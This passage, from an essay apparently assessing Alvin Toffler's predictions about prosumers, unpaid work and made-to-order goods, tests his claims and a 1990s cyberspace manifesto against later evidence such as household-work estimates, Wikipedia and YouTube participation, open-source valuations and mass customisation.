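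Its main economic claim is that "inexpensive knowledge destroys economies-of-scale". But it also quotes the writer Peter Huber as saying that people can replicate information at almost no cost. That leads to the opposite conclusion, because cheap copying favours large companies. A search engine also learns from its users' searches, so the one with the most users tends to give the best results.

The manifesto's best example was the computer industry, where start-ups did break IBM's dominance in the 1980s, and regulators had little to do with it. But by 1994 Microsoft already supplied the operating system for most personal computers, so cheap chips had replaced a dominant hardware maker with a dominant software maker. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

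Dyson and colleagues thought markets would still need policing. They wanted antitrust law to replace the regulation of telephone and cable companies, but admitted that "no sensible framework exists today" for the antitrust questions ahead. They worried about the owners of the wires, who could ration a limited number of channels. But the stronger monopolies came from search and social networks, where space was not scarce.

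### The size of the unpaid economy

Toffler expected prosumers, people who produce for their own use, to take work away from the market. He divided the economy into Sector A, unpaid work, and Sector B, production for sale. He thought Sector A was growing again and complained that national accounts left it out.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, has since estimated how much household work would add to them. This is the broadest available measure of Sector A, and it shows a decline. Cooking, cleaning, childcare, repairs and similar work would have added 37% to national output in 1965 but only 23% in 2014, according to a 2016 paper by bureau economist Benjamin Bridgman. Time spent on this work also fell, from about 26 hours a week in 1965 to 22 in 2010, as many women took paid jobs and families bought more meals and childcare. The bureau values the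 work at a housekeeper's wage, and a different wage would change the percentages but not the hours.

Toffler also claimed that the spread of markets was nearly complete, because few people remained outside them and people were again doing for themselves some of the services they had paid for. Since then, trade has risen from less than 40% of world output to nearly 60%, and companies such as Airbnb and Uber have made it easy to sell a night in a spare room or a ride in a private car.

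Some of the practices Toffler cited did spread. By 1976 about 15% of West German filling stations were self-service, and they sold 35% of the petrol. Self-service is now normal in Germany and in every American state except New Jersey. Toffler also took home pregnancy tests as a sign of the times, and home testing expanded greatly during the pandemic, when the American government posted hundreds of millions of Covid tests to households. But neither self-service petrol nor home testing replaces much of the market.

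Unpaid production online is closer to what Toffler hoped for, though fewer people do it than its fame suggests. In a typical month, hundreds of millions of people read the English Wikipedia, which has more than seven million articles, but only about 40,000 make five or more edits. In a random sample of YouTube videos published in 2023 by Ryan McGrady, Ethan Zuckerman and colleagues, the median video had 39 views. Fewer than 4% of the videos had reached 10,000 views, and those received about 94% of all views.

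Economists have tried hardest to value open-source software, which anyone may use and change. In a 2024 paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used programs from scratch would cost about $4 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion. The higher figure measures the benefit of sharing the work, but it is an upper limit, because companies would buy a commercial substitute before writing everything themselves.

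Much of this labour is paid, however. The Linux Foundation reported in 2017 that unpaid developers made only about 8% of the changes to the core of Linux, the best-known open-source system. Most of the rest came from employees of companies such as Intel and Red Hat. These companies needed the software themselves, so the prosumer in this case is often a corporation.

### Freedom or free labour

Ritzer and Jurgenson (2010), in *Production, Consumption, Prosumption*, distinguish between customers' unpaid work in a fast-food restaurant and users' unpaid work on a website. They consider it ordinary exploitation when diners do a waiter's job for free by carrying their trays and clearing their tables. The charge is harder to apply to people who upload photographs or edit articles, because they seem to enjoy it, choose what to make, and usually pay nothing for the service.

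Companies also found that volunteers could object to working without pay. In 2009 LinkedIn, the professional networking site, asked members which reward other than money they would like for translating the site. One translator replied that he would prefer "cash". Facebook had more success, and got volunteers to translate its site into over 20 languages and vote on the wording.

Part of Ritzer and Jurgenson's case for a new kind of capitalism was that these companies gave their services away and struggled to make a profit. They expected most to go on losing money, and Facebook was then spending far more than it earned. But free services proved well suited to capitalism once advertisers paid for them, and Facebook's owner, Meta, made a profit of $62 billion in 2024.

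Comor (2010), in *Digital prosumption and alienation*, disputes Toffler's larger hope that prosuming would end alienation, the sense that one's work belongs to someone else. Following Marx, he argues that people are alienated by becoming tools of someone else's production, not by using machines. He concludes that most prosumers will stay "relatively powerless tools of capital", some will be creative tools, and a minority with unusual abilities will gain real independence. The lopsided viewing on YouTube fits this ranking. But his argument is mainly a reading of Marx, and it explains little about people who post a video of a child's birthday party for twelve relatives and get what they wanted from it.

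Another objection is that Toffler's concept of the prosumer does not fit the web. According to snurb.info, the prosumer "remains a child of the industrial age", whereas people who create content online may replace professional producers altogether. Toffler was thinking of a householder fixing a pipe or a customer sending measurements to a factory. A Wikipedia editor writes for strangers and expects neither payment nor a finished product.

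The money at stake for one person is small. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $49 for each of its daily users. Someone who spent half an hour a day on its services would have earned 27 cents an hour if the company had given its users all of that revenue. Users in rich countries bring in several times as much, but still far less than a wage. YouTube does share its advertising income, and paid more than $100 billion to creators and media companies in the four years to 2025. Low pay is therefore a weaker complaint than lack of control. A person whose income depends on one company's recommendations has no say when the company changes them, whereas a Wikipedia editor can vote on many of the site's decisions.

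### Goods made to order

Toffler gave impressive examples of short production runs. A Western Electric plant made over 400 kinds of circuit pack, some of them two at a time. An analysis of $9.1 billion of Pentagon purchases found that 78% of the money went on goods made in lots of fewer than 100. But measuring by money gives a fighter jet as much weight as a very large number of helmets, and armies had always bought jets in relatively small numbers, so the figure doesn't show that production runs were getting shorter.

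Robert Anderson, a manufacturing expert at the RAND Corporation, made the boldest forecast. He thought that in 20 years, or by about 2000, people would design their own suits at home and computers would cut and sew them. Toffler added that standard sizes might disappear. Levi's began selling made-to-measure jeans in 1994 and stopped about ten years later. In 2020 Adidas closed two highly automated factories, in Germany and the United States, that it had built to make small batches of shoes near its customers.

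The laser cutter that Toffler admired automated cutting, which is easier to automate than sewing. Cloth stretches and folds, so machines still sew badly, and workers in low-wage countries do most of the sewing. Garments from Bangladesh travel for weeks, which suits large orders in standard sizes. Small production runs have still become more common. The online retailer Shein typically tests a new design with 100 or 200 pieces and orders more if they sell. Its customers can choose from an enormous variety of designs, but Shein doesn't make the clothes to their measurements.

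Full customisation has succeeded for products that are useless if they fit poorly. Makers of hearing aids print shells from a scan of the wearer's ear, and Align Technology makes about a million plastic dental braces a day, each a different shape. Factories can therefore produce unique objects on a huge scale. No statistical office counts custom-made goods, so their share of manufacturing is unknown, but few other examples are easy to find in an ordinary home.

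Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year in a handful of models, although Toffler's theory predicts that uniformity will survive mainly in old industries. Hardly any two of these phones have the same apps, messages and photographs. Because a chip can do different jobs by running different programs, the manufacturer can make every device alike and leave the variety to software. Toffler wrote that a single Texas Instruments chip replaced 175 parts in the Canon AE-1 camera, but he did not draw this conclusion.
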